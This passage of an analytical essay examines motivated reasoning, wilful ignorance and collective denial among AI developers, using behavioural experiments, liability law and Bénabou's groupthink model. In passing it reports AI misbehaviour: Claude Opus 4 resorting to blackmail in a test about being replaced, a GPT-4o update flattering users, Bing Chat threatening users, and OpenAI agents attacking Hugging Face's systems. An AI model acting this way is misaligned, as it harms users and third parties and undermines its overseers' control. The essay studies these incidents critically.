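Citizens' views of AI affect how they read evidence about it. In *Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy*, Hemesath and Tepe (2025) ran two preregistered survey experiments in Germany to test how well people interpret simple statistics about an AI system's performance. The systems allocated parking permits, drove cars, or predicted which prisoners would reoffend. People's general feelings about AI biased their reading of the figures in all three cases, an effect Hemesath and Tepe call substantial. People's preferences for stricter AI regulation had a less consistent effect.

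Someone who distrusts AI may reasonably doubt a report that it works well, but distrust doesn't justify misreading the report. The study therefore shows a bias, though not one caused by a financial stake. The respondents already held their attitudes before the study, and most of them presumably had little to gain or lose from the answer.

Researchers who build the technology have more at stake. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed fifteen people working in AI and biotechnology, many of them very senior. Several said they preferred building things to thinking about how to govern them, and a senior AI researcher called the subject "boring and distressing". A computer scientist said people in his field know somebody will have to create institutions to control what they are building, but assume it is "somebody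 else's job". Another interviewee thought researchers enjoy discovery so much that they would find some reason to continue whatever the danger.

These remarks fit the theory well, but several of them describe the speaker's colleagues, not the speaker. Interviewees tended to present themselves as exceptions who took governance seriously, and some had detailed proposals for regulation, often for a field close to their own. People may see the risks of other people's work more clearly than the risks of their own, but fifteen interviews can't establish that.

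Biology has a sharper example of scientists defending work that others wanted to restrict. In 2011 researchers altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets. Critics feared an accidental release, and in 2014 funding for such research was paused, though the pause has since been lifted. According to Nathan and Hyams, the scientists who ran the experiments argued that critics exaggerated the chance of a laboratory escape and ignored recent improvements in biosecurity. That belief would suit the scientists, but they would also say this if they understood laboratory safety better than their critics did, and we can't tell from the dispute alone which explanation is right.

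Neither of these studies tested the question directly by randomly giving people a stake in AI and then measuring their beliefs about its risks. Mayraz's design could be adapted to do this. An experimenter would pay half the participants more if an AI company's share price rose and the other half more if it fell, show everyone the same safety evaluation, and ask them how likely a serious accident was within a year. The stake would still be tiny beside an AI employee's shares, and participants would lack an employee's years of work and loyalty. Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence about staff, but a clear difference would show that even a small financial interest can influence judgements of this risk.

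### How much would carry over to AI developers?

The best-supported effect is that people judge ambiguous evidence in their own favour when they have something real at stake. Experiments with wheat prices and with shocks both found this effect, and it shrinks as the evidence becomes clearer. The finding that the effect of bad news on beliefs fades over time also comes from a careful design, but mostly from one set of experiments with students. There is much weaker evidence that people give good news more weight than bad as soon as they hear it.

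The measured effects are moderate. Mayraz's gap of 4% of the price range is the difference between two groups pulled in opposite directions, so each may have moved by only about 2%. Zimmermann's participants recovered about ten points of confidence in a month. Near the middle of the scale, a ten-point change, say from 50% to 60%, multiplies the odds by 1.5. If an actor in the five-actor example reduced the odds of catastrophe by the same factor, its estimate would fall from 0.10 to about 0.07. That would be low enough to excuse an actor that gives the others' losses a quarter of the weight of its own, since its threshold is 0.10, but not an actor that counts all five losses fully, since its threshold is 0.04. This conversion between different kinds of belief is rough, but it shows why a modest bias could change some decisions and not others.

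Groups can correct their members' errors if the errors differ. Forsythe and colleagues (1999) studied markets in which people trade on the outcome of an election. Traders gave too high a probability to the results they preferred, and a laboratory market reproduced the effect. The relative prices still predicted quite well, apparently because the traders' hopes inflated all the prices in the same proportion. A market includes people who want different outcomes, whereas most staff at an AI company hold shares in it. If that stake distorts their judgement, it probably pushes most of them the same way, so averaging their opinions won't remove the distortion.

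Professional experience does not reliably prevent this bias. The cattle producers knew their trade and were still optimistic until they saw the breeding data, and the securitisation managers worked with mortgages every day. Mayraz suggests that people with a lot at stake will pay for better information, which reduces the bias by reducing the uncertainty. He adds that where well-informed experts still disagree, as they often do about markets, politics and war, there must be a good deal of uncertainty that buying more information cannot remove.

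AI developers face both situations. They can test whether a model helps a novice break into a computer network, and repeat the test until the result is hard to dispute. But no test on today's models can settle how likely a much more capable system is to escape control in five years' time, and experts' estimates differ widely. The laboratory evidence suggests that a developer's stake should bias the second judgement more than the first. That bias could grow or shrink over time. A single warning may fade within months, as the test scores did in Bonn, but developers in 2026 have received new warnings almost every week.

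## When do people and companies choose not to find out?

The students who predicted wheat prices and those who took the intelligence test in Bonn received the evidence, then interpreted or remembered it in their own favour. People can also avoid evidence. Wilful ignorance means avoiding easily available information because it might oblige one to act. It doesn't require a false belief. A shopper who never asks how a factory treats its workers may be well aware that she doesn't know, and she can still buy its goods with an easier conscience than if she had asked.

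### A button that many people leave alone

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) paired strangers anonymously and let one of each pair, the decider, choose between two options that set both people's pay. In the first version, deciders could see that option A paid them $6 and the other person $1, while option B paid each of them $5. Seventy-four percent chose B.

In the second version, the decider still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but didn't know which of two equally likely tables applied to the other person.

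| | Decider gets | Other person gets, if interests conflict | Other person gets, if interests coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| Option B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

Deciders could click a button for free to find out which table applied, but 44% never clicked, and 86% of those chose A. Of the deciders who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% chose A. Among all deciders whose interests actually conflicted with the other person's, 37% chose the fair option, half the share that did so when everyone saw the payments.

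If the decider doesn't click, the other person gets $3 on average whichever option she picks, so she may as well take the extra dollar. By clicking, she can make sure the other person gets $5, but half the time this costs her a dollar. So clicking costs her 50 cents on average and gives the other person an extra $2. Most people accepted the same trade in the first version, giving up one dollar so that the other person got four more. Spiekermann (2013) concludes in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* that people cannot care only about how the money ends up, because anyone who did would either click or have chosen selfishly in the first version too. Dana and his co-authors' explanation is that many people act fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. They call people's uncertainty about the harm they do "moral wiggle room" when it lets them act selfishly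 and still feel fair.

A more charitable explanation, which Spiekermann has proposed with a colleague, is that some deciders may sincerely think fairness demands a sacrifice only when it is certain to help. People reason similarly about AI when they say that nobody needs to pay for safety until somebody has demonstrated the danger. But this principle concerns what to do while ignorant, and the deciders could have found out with one click. Spiekermann holds that we have obligations of inquiry, meaning we ought to find out a fact if doing so is easy and likely to lead to a better outcome.

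The click might have put people off, since it took a little effort and delayed their payment. People also tend to judge a harmful omission less harshly than a harmful act, and not clicking is an omission. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed most of the differences between finding out and staying ignorant by having deciders open one of two folders, only one of which showed the other person's payments. Opening either took the same effort and time, and not even the experimenters knew who had chosen what. Of the deciders, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant, and everyone who did so took the selfish option. The experiment had only 54 students, half of them deciders. Of those who looked and found a conflict, 60% still took the extra dollar.

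Many larger experiments have since used the same design. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 studies, with 6,531 participants in total, and found that 40% of people avoided easily available information about how their choice affected others. Generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it.

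### An excuse or an oversight?

People who don't press the button may just not be paying attention. If they are avoiding the information to have an excuse, we still need to explain why ignorance would help someone who knows she chose it. *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2017) models people as unsure how good they are and judging themselves by their actions, much as they would judge a stranger. In this model, a selfish choice made with full knowledge is strong evidence that they are not good, but the same choice made in ignorance leaves open the possibility that they would have acted well had they known.

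A simplified example shows how this can work. The shares below are invented to resemble the results of the original experiment.

| What the person cares about | Share of people | Payments in view | Payments hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other person's pay | 35% | Gives up the dollar | Looks, and gives up the dollar if necessary |
| Thinking of herself as decent | 40% | Gives up the dollar | Doesn't look, and takes $6 |
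| Money only | 25% | Takes $6 | Doesn't look, and takes $6 |

Suppose that a person in the middle row would pay $1.20 to be sure that she isn't in the bottom row. When she can see the payments, taking the $6 would prove to her that she is selfish, so she gives up the dollar. When the payments are hidden, not looking shows that she isn't truly generous, because truly generous people always look. But of every 100 people, 65 don't look, and 40 of those are like her, so she can still put the chance that she isn't in the bottom row at 40/65, or about 0.62. Looking would raise that chance to 1, which is worth 0.38 × $1.20, or about 46 cents, to her. Looking costs 50 cents on average, so she doesn't press the button. Hiding the payments cuts fair choices from 75% to 35%, although nobody's character has changed and nobody has deceived herself about the facts.

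If the model is right, people should avoid information only while it can still put pressure on their choice. An earlier version of the paper, *Self-image and strategic ignorance in moral dilemmas*, describes two experiments that support this. Many people looked at the other person's payments only after making their choice, and some gave up money to stay ignorant. Inattention doesn't explain either result well, since someone who pays to avoid a fact has noticed that it is available.

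Vu and colleagues also tested for inattention by comparing people who chose to look with people who were given the information without asking. If people skip the information out of carelessness, those who look should be about as generous as those who had no choice. If less generous people skip it to have an excuse, those who look should be more generous. They were, by about seven percentage points. This supports the excuse explanation but doesn't prove it, because attentive people could also be kinder. In the original experiment, there was almost no difference between the two groups. Of the handful of people who looked and found a conflict, 75% chose fairly, compared with 74% of those given the information in the first version.

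How often people avoid information varies a great deal. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, reviewed 14 articles that used the original game and found that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant, with a median of 44%. Some of the variation is easy to explain. People look more often when information is cheaper or fairness costs them less, and less often when they are short of time or think others approve of not looking.

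Other results are harder to explain. In one of Grossman's experiments, far fewer deciders stayed ignorant when they had to actively choose whether to look, and fewer still when they saw the information unless they declined it. Larson and Capra also required an active choice, yet half of their deciders stayed ignorant. Some experiments, including studies in Norway and others involving donations or trust, found no effect. Small changes in wording or screen layout can matter, and Grossman and Hua accept that inattention and limited memory may explain a sizeable part of what looks like avoidance.

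The 40% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many companies avoid learning about their products. The findings on defaults and deadlines are more suggestive, because a company may run a safety test unless somebody cancels it, or only if somebody asks for it in the last week before a launch.

Ignorance is also a poor excuse when an actor's risk estimate is already high before it investigates. In the five-actor example, an actor that counts everyone's losses should pay for safety at a risk of 0.10, whether or not it learns more. But an actor whose threshold is 0.15 can decline at 0.10 with a clear conscience, and it would rather not run a test that might raise the estimate to 0.18.

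### How the law can reward not testing

A company may have a financial reason to stay ignorant, however its managers feel about themselves. Suppose a new product has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous product does harm of 100. A test that costs 1 shows whether the product is dangerous, and making a dangerous product safe costs 20. A company that tests the product and fixes it if necessary spends 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 3 on average. A company that doesn't test causes average harm of 0.1 × 100 = 10, so testing is worthwhile for society. Whether it is worthwhile for the company depends on when the courts make it pay for the harm.

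| Rule | Average cost if it tests | Average cost if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| It pays for all the harm it causes (strict liability) | 3 | 10 |
| It pays only if it was careless, given what it knew | 3 | 0 |
| It pays only if it was careless, and failing to test counts as careless | 3 | 10 |

The middle row has a zero because the expected harm is 10 if the company hasn't tested, and spending 20 to prevent it would be unreasonable. The economist Steven Shavell showed formally in 1992 that companies have the right incentive to learn about risk if they pay for all the harm they do, or if courts judge both the decision not to find out and the precautions that followed.

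Courts in the United States sometimes judge the decision not to find out. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver, which could have picked up weather warnings. Most tugboats had none either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. On this reasoning, an AI company could be negligent for skipping an inexpensive test that its competitors also skip.

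In American lawsuits each side can demand the other's internal documents, so a test report may become evidence against the company that commissioned it. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that such a report can help to prove that the product caused the injury. It can also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages on top of compensation. In the example, suppose that only one victim in five could prove what caused the harm without the company's own records. Under strict liability a company that didn't test would then expect to pay 2, less than the 3 it costs to test and repair. A company that could pay out no more than 20 before going bankrupt would also expect to pay 2. Ramakrishnan points out that, under strict liability, a developer worth less than a trillion dollars has no financial reason to prefer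 a 1% chance of doing one trillion dollars of damage to a 1% chance of doing five trillion, since either would bankrupt it.

He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for medicines or cars, whose makers face regulators as well as lawsuits. It may even affect how a company releases a model. If criminals use a model that runs on its developer's servers, the developer may have logs of what they did. Victims will struggle to prove which model was used if it was one that anyone can download, so releasing a model for download may carry less legal risk for the developer even though it is more dangerous. Ramakrishnan wants the law to require developers to investigate risks, because he doubts that any change to liability would be enough.

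Testing can also protect a company in court. Ramakrishnan accepts that a developer could offer its tests as proof of reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that careful documentation reduces liability, citing research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that evidence of good governance counts in an operator's favour. Neither has data on AI companies. Ramakrishnan reasons partly from lawsuits over toxic substances, and the nuclear operators already had to satisfy inspectors. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what a company expects to find. Clean results help in court, so a company has the least to gain from testing where it most expects problems.

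The doctrine of wilful blindness lets a court treat someone who deliberately avoided a fact as if he had known it. In Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the defendant must believe that the fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying.

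The first condition does not cover sincere optimists. A chief executive may be wilfully blind if she cancels a test because she fears the result, but not if she cancels it because she is convinced that the product is harmless, even if her conviction is a motivated belief. She can still be liable for ordinary negligence, which depends on what a careful person would have found out, not on what she suspected. The doctrine is also hard to apply to organisations in which nobody takes a deliberate step to avoid finding out. Kierans and colleagues cite research that described "strategic overlooking of 'uncomfortable knowledge'" in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011, by people who were following the formal safety procedures.

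### What AI developers test and what they leave alone

A developer may have published nothing about a danger because it never looked, because it looked and kept the result private, or because nobody yet knows how to measure the danger. Not looking is wilful ignorance only if a test was feasible and the developer had some idea of what it might show. Knowing of a danger and talking as if there were none is strategic optimism. Being unable to measure a danger is not a fault in itself, but a developer can use it as an excuse.

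People who hide what they know behave differently from people who avoid knowing it. Spiekermann describes an experiment on a German newspaper's website in which 701 readers decided how much of either €1,000 or €3,000 to give away. Among those with €3,000, 7.6% gave exactly €500, half of the smaller sum, when the recipient would not learn the true amount, compared with 2.6% when the recipient would. The people hiding the larger sum knew the facts and relied on the recipient's ignorance. Telling the recipient therefore made this less common, but it would not affect a decider who had chosen not to find out.

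The clearest AI case of withholding comes from 2023, when Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. They think a report would have helped other researchers and harmed Microsoft's image. We can't tell from outside how thoroughly Microsoft investigated, so the missing report could reflect a lack of curiosity as well as a wish for secrecy.

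Developers have also published safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a safety report about three weeks later. Google may have run the tests before the release, but people outside the company had no way to check until the report came out.

Several lawsuits allege that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested too little. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with GPT-4o, claims that OpenAI moved the model's launch up to May 2024 to beat Google by a day. They say the company cut months of planned safety evaluation to a week, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who asked for more time. Ramakrishnan, who summarises the complaints, also quotes OpenAI's reply that it tested the model thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model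 passed.

Even if the allegations are true, they are clearer evidence of haste than of wilful ignorance. Pressing the button in the experiment was free, but a few more weeks of testing could have lost OpenAI its lead over Google. A company that understands the risk and won't accept the delay is an ordinary free-rider. To show wilful ignorance, the families would need evidence that someone at OpenAI wanted the tests cut short because of what they might reveal.

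A later episode with the same model shows a more innocent way of failing to find out. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI said it had no test designed to track this behaviour before release. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI relied on trials with users, which had gone well. The testers' doubts were easy to outweigh because they were not quantified.

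Casper and colleagues think that this kind of imbalance runs through all the evidence on AI. Developers can easily train a language model not to make openly hateful remarks about a group, and can easily check that the training worked. Subtler bias in the words the model associates with different people survives the training and is much harder to detect. One review found that many tests of harmlessness mostly tracked how capable a model was in general. A danger with no precedent leaves no data until the first accident. Anyone who waits for proof before acting will therefore wait longest on the risks that are hardest to measure, however large those risks are.

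The people who gather the evidence often have a stake in it too. Casper and colleagues cite a study of 100 influential machine learning papers, whose stated values overwhelmingly concerned performance and rarely users' rights. They add that most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money, and that a prominent article calling for "evidence-based" AI policy didn't list company ties held by five of its seventeen authors. These ties don't make the article wrong, and its main concern, that governments might commit themselves to bad rules on thin evidence, is reasonable. Casper and colleagues' best point, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that if companies control most of the evidence, refusing to require more disclosure until there is more evidence keeps the evidence scarce.

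Interviews with people who build AI products show how a risk can go unexamined without anybody deciding to ignore it. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM who were building agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The developers focused most on risks to the product itself, such as inaccurate results, failures in use and loss of customers' trust, and less on effects on society such as job losses. Twenty-two said safeguards increased engineering costs, and fifteen described risks that they saw as belonging to another team. One said he was "the tech guy" and that regulatory worries were "not really my concern".

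Some of what they said fits the theory of excuses. Fourteen developers judged risks partly by how far they trusted the systems they were using, and one worried less about a certain kind of error because his agents "don't hallucinate anymore". He may well have been right, but this is a small example of the belief that a problem is already under control. But several developers gave higher priority to risks that nobody knew how to fix, which we would not expect from people looking for reasons to ignore them. IBM is not a frontier developer. Lee and colleagues also recruited people who had already worked on risks, so the average product team may pay less attention to risks than these developers did.

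Frontier developers have also done a good deal of voluntary testing and publishing, which counts against the idea that they choose not to find out. In May 2025 Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often resorted to blackmail in a fictional test in which it was about to be replaced and had compromising information about the engineer responsible. Anthropic had built the scenario itself and could have left it out of the report. A company that wanted to avoid or hide such findings would have had no reason to design the test and publish the result. OpenAI's explanation of the flattery problem was also embarrassing to the company.

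Findings about what a model can do are weaker evidence of candour because they also advertise the product. Ramakrishnan quotes Anthropic's April 2026 claim that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The claim is alarming, but customers can also take it as a sign that the model is very good at security work. Admissions that a model lied, schemed or misled its users help sales less, although they can still help a company's reputation for honesty.

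Published results can't show which tests a developer decided against. Kierans and colleagues note that companies may use their most advanced systems internally for long periods without any regulator seeing them, and outsiders then can't tell whether a company didn't test for a danger or just didn't report it. Independent testers could help settle this, but Ramakrishnan doubts that they are independent enough. Many of them used to work for the developers, probably still own shares in those companies, and need the companies' permission to examine the models. But that background also gives them the expertise that makes their findings useful, and few people without it could do the work.

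## How does denial spread through a company or an industry?

In the single-actor models, each person deceives herself regardless of what others believe. When people work together, someone who takes a warning seriously can raise it with a colleague who doesn't, but this safeguard fails if everyone is ignoring the warning. In collective denial, members of a group each ignore bad news partly because the others do. A company could be full of optimists for other reasons without being in collective denial, for instance because it hired optimists or because all its staff own the same shares.

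### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis gave the best-known account of such groups in 1972. He studied decisions by American governments, including the failed Bay of Pigs invasion, the Cuban missile crisis and the escalation of the Vietnam war, and looked for habits that recurred in the decisions that ended in disaster. He called the pattern groupthink. Members feel invulnerable and sure of their own morality. They explain away warnings together, think little of outsiders, pressure anyone who dissents and keep their own doubts to themselves, so everyone seems to agree. Some take it upon themselves to shield the group from unwelcome information.

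Groupthink became a very popular idea, but later researchers disputed Janis's account of those episodes. A list of habits drawn from disasters is also weak evidence, because inquiries rarely examine groups that ignored their doubters and succeeded. The habits might be nearly as common in groups that do well. The term covers both sincere belief and silence, and an official who doubts the plan but keeps quiet is not in denial.

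### When one person's denial tempts another

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, replaced Janis's list with a single mechanism. People in his model don't pressure each other, and they learn nothing by watching each other because they all receive the same news.

The members of a group share a project. News about it arrives, which is good with probability *q* and bad otherwise. After bad news, each member either accepts it or denies it, by explaining it away or putting it out of mind, which costs her a small amount *m*. She then decides whether to press on, at a cost in effort of *c*, or to stop. Until the results come in, she looks forward to them or dreads them, and *s* measures how strongly, as it did for the actor that buried alarming evidence. Her eventual result is

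*θ* × (*α* × her own effort + (1 − *α*) × the average effort of the others),

where effort is 1 for pressing on and 0 for stopping. The value of pressing on, *θ*, is *θ*H after good news and *θ*L after bad news. The share of her result that depends on what the others do is 1 − *α*, which Bénabou calls the degree of spillovers. A discount factor *δ* shrinks later payoffs, and setting it at 1 means that people care about the future as much as the present.

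As in Bénabou's earlier work with Tirole, a member who always suppresses bad news knows that she does this, so she puts the chance of good news at its usual value, *q*. Bénabou assumes that this is high enough for her to continue, while a member who knows the news is bad will stop.

Whether denial spreads depends on the sign of *θ*L. If it is negative, pressing on after bad news harms everybody, so a member who accepts the news must also accept that her colleagues are about to make matters worse. The more of them are in denial, the bleaker the truth becomes and the more she wants to avoid it. Bénabou calls this "Mutually Assured Delusion", and his typical cases are firms such as Enron and Lehman Brothers, whose strategies could be very profitable or ruinous.

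If *θ*L is positive, the project still does some good after bad news, though too little to justify one person's effort. A member then benefits when her colleagues keep working despite the news. Their work makes the truth easier for her to accept, so their denial gives her less reason to deny it herself. Bénabou's examples include team sports and political campaigns.

Both situations may occur in an AI company. Some researchers might keep working on a safety method despite disappointing results because they can't believe it has failed. If the method has any value, their stubbornness helps their colleagues. Similar optimism about releasing a model that nobody can control would harm their colleagues, so on Bénabou's argument only this second kind of optimism should spread.

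### Two stable outcomes

Suppose there are five members and each one's result is the average of what all five do, so *α* = 0.2. Let *θ*H = 1, *θ*L = −2, *q* = 0.8, *δ* = 1, *c* = 0.06 and *m* = 0.02. (These numbers are invented too.) After bad news, a member's overall payoff depends on her own response and on that of the other four:

| | Others face the news | Others deny it |
|---|---|---|
| She faces it | 0 | −1.6 − 1.6*s* |
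| She denies it | −0.48 + *s* | −2.08 + 0.4*s* |

If everybody faces the news, they all stop and lose nothing. A lone denier loses 0.08 through effort and keeping the news out of mind, and another 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 through her mistake, for a total of 0.48. In return, she expects a result of 1 while she waits. She believes this completely because she normally faces facts, so she trusts a memory clear of bad news. Denial is worth it to her only if *s* is above 0.48.

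When the other four deny the news, they press on, and she loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from their mistakes whatever she does. If she faces the news, she also dreads that loss. If she denies it, she spends or loses the same extra 0.48 as before, but expects 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−2) = 0.4 instead of −1.6. Her outlook improves by 2, compared with 1 among realists, so denial is worth it if *s* is above 0.48 / 2 = 0.24.

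For any *s* between 0.24 and 0.48, both realism and collective denial are stable. At *s* = 0.3, for example, a member of a group of realists gets 0 by facing the news and −0.18 by denying it, while a member of a group of deniers gets −2.08 by facing it and −1.96 by denying it. Each does best by doing what the others do. At this value of *s*, the tipping point comes when members face bad news about 45% of the time. Above that rate, the group drifts towards realism, and below it towards denial.

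Two outcomes are possible if

(1 − *q*) × (*θ*H − *θ*L) < (1 − *α*) × (−*θ*L).

The left side of the condition is the comfort that a habitual denier loses because she can't fully trust her own optimism. The right side is the damage from other people's mistakes, which a denier avoids foreseeing. In the example, 0.6 is less than 1.6, so the condition holds. It would fail if more than 70% of each member's result depended on her own choice.

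Someone working alone, with *α* = 1, would stay fully realistic up to *s* = 2.08 because she would bear the entire loss of 2 from her own mistake. So people who would never deceive themselves alone may all do so in a group. Contagion explains only part of this difference. The threshold first falls from 2.08 to 0.48 because most of the damage from each member's mistake lands on the other four, just as an actor who shares the losses from a catastrophe loses less through denial. The others' denial then halves the threshold to 0.24.

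Collective denial leaves its members worse off. At *s* = 0.3, each gets −1.96 after bad news, when all could have had 0. They also enjoy good news less, because habitual deniers never fully trust it. Averaged over good and bad news, denial lowers each member's payoff by about 0.54, so the group, like the single actor, would want a rule against looking away.

Members of a group may not want to hear bad news once it has arrived. Bénabou considers a dissenter who reminds the group of news it has suppressed. If everybody has already put in their effort, she can only make them feel worse, and they will ignore her or try to silence her. If she speaks earlier, they could still stop in time, and in the example nearly everyone would be better off if the group listened. But a member who listens while the rest carry on gets a payoff of −2.08 instead of −1.96, so they have to change course together.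 Bénabou calls this the curse of Cassandra, after the prophetess whom nobody believed.

The mechanism also applies to wilful ignorance. In another version of the model, people choose whether to learn the facts rather than how to remember them. If one member's decision to stay uninformed increases the risks others bear, they become keener to stay uninformed too.

### How beliefs pass down from leaders

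Members of a company do not have equal power over one another. A manager's bad investment can put her staff out of work, but she loses little if they work too hard on a project that is going to fail.

If one manager replaces the other four members in the example, and her mistakes do the same harm to a worker, the worker's payoffs stay the same as in the table. If *s* is 0.3, the worker faces the news when the manager does and denies it when the manager denies it. The manager's choice hardly depends on the worker, who can't do her much harm. Bénabou proves that, for a range of values, the manager's response to bad news depends only on her own feelings and costs, and the staff follow her into full realism or full denial. The staff influence her only when both sides are partly in denial.

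This could explain how misperceptions at the top of an organisation spread downwards. Workers find it harder to admit to themselves that a project is dangerous when they know their manager will continue with it anyway, even if they neither admire nor fear the manager and find her arguments unconvincing. In an AI company, a chief executive who dismissed warnings could change what staff sincerely believe as well as what they dare to say. The model also implies that replacing that chief executive with a realist could reverse the change without any new evidence about AI.

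### Why worse news can break denial or deepen it

In the model, worse news can either weaken or strengthen denial, because a lower *θ*L makes a denier's own mistake more harmful but also makes her colleagues' mistakes more frightening to think about.

Suppose the harm from pressing on rises from 1 to 2, so *θ*L falls from −1 to −2. In the example, this raises what a denier spends and loses by her choice from 0.28 to 0.48, or about 70%, while the improvement in her outlook rises from 1.4 to 2, or about 40%. Because the first amount grows faster, collective denial now takes a stronger dread of bad news, and the threshold for *s* rises from 0.20 to 0.24. A group with *s* at 0.22 would therefore stop denying the problem.

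If the evidence is much harder to put out of mind, with *m* at 0.5, the same worsening raises the cost of denial by about 25%, from 0.76 to 0.96, while the comfort still rises by 40%. The threshold for collective denial falls from 0.54 to 0.48. A group with *s* at 0.5 would accept the milder news but could either accept or deny the worse news. In Bénabou's general formula, worse news is more likely to deepen denial when members' outcomes are closely tied and when they started out confident that the project was sound.

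More frequent or more frightening warnings about AI might therefore not make every company more cautious. They should work best where people would suffer directly from their own mistakes, and worst where people feel that the outcome depends mostly on others.

### The record outside AI

When Bénabou published the model, nobody had formally studied motivated belief at the level of a firm or a market. He relied on inquiries and case studies, and found that people at NASA, Enron, financial regulators and investment banks had avoided evidence and shifted their standards of proof in similar ways. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, for instance, blamed the agency's "optimistic organizational thinking".

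Part of his evidence is that Enron's employees held on average 58% of their pension savings in company stock. Most never sold, though they could have at almost any time. At Bear Stearns, employees still owned 30% of the bank's stock on its last day. Foote and colleagues found that banks kept many of their own mortgage securities and lost heavily on them. The banks' analysts understood quite well what a fall in house prices would do to the securities, but gave it a very low probability, even after prices had begun to fall nationwide.

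Like the securitisation managers who bought houses at the peak, these people were probably sincere. Their sincerity doesn't show that denial spread among them, since employees of a bank have the same employer and the same stake, and each may have made the same mistake independently. Most of the cases also come from failures, so they have the same weakness as Janis's list.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

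Nobody appears to have tested Bénabou's model on AI companies. They do resemble the groups he expects to be most prone to collective denial, because they work on new, complex technology that is usually profitable but might occasionally be disastrous. The closest look inside one of them comes from David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches. In October 2026 he explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned after three and a half years. According to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that OpenAI's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

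OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems and strengthens its safeguards in response, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Robinson called this trial and error, and wrote that it "guarantees periodic failures" which grow as the systems become more capable (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said it was working more with outside evaluators and trying to catch bad behaviour earlier in training.

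Robinson describes an optimism that the matter is in hand, which is an excusing belief. He may be right that it pervades the company, but that alone is not evidence of collective denial. A company that looks for problems in order to fix them is seeking at least one kind of bad news. Robinson traces the attitude to people who "have succeeded through their extreme confidence", but their optimism could be an honest lesson from experience. If every fault so far has been fixable, it is natural to expect the next one to be. That reasoning doesn't extend to a failure that nobody can undo, because fixing smaller faults is little evidence about it. Contagion would require, for example, staff who took a danger seriously until they saw that their leaders would not, and Robinson reports nothing like that.

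One part of his account does resemble the curse of Cassandra. According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, he felt he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company moved. When launches follow closely on one another, dissenters have little time to speak before people commit themselves. Overwork alone would have the same effect. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Janis listed pressure on dissenters as a symptom of groupthink, but there is no public evidence that the stated reason was a pretext, and Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch reported no connection with Robinson's departure.

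OpenAI's response to bad news is better evidence about its culture than what its critics or spokespeople said. In July 2026 a large group of its AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Financial Express reported that Robinson called such incidents "typical of the industry". According to OpenAI's August technical report, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the breach at the same time as OpenAI's. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks.

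By early October, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations about the activity of rogue agents and paused the training of its most advanced models. It had also dropped the planned release of a new model after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken*, a Guardian report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, describes these steps.

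People in denial press on after bad news, but OpenAI stopped several things it had wanted to do, at some loss to itself. This clearly counts against the idea that it was ignoring the evidence, but how much depends on how easy the evidence was to ignore. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew who was behind it, so *m* was very high, and even a company inclined to denial would have had trouble forgetting it. The cancelled release is stronger evidence, because the concerns came from inside the company and outsiders might never have learned of them. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny by then, and a company that cared only about lawsuits or regulation might have paused as well.

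The pauses also don't show what people at OpenAI believe about larger dangers. They may accept every detail of the breach and still regard it as one more fault that better safeguards will fix. Judging what the breach means for much more capable systems leaves more room for bias, and the effect of bad news can fade, as it did in Bonn. If OpenAI resumes training once it has better safeguards, it may be following the evidence. It would be more suspicious if its staff's private estimates of the risk fell back to their June level without anyone having found a reason to lower them.

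### Do rivals and states fit the model?

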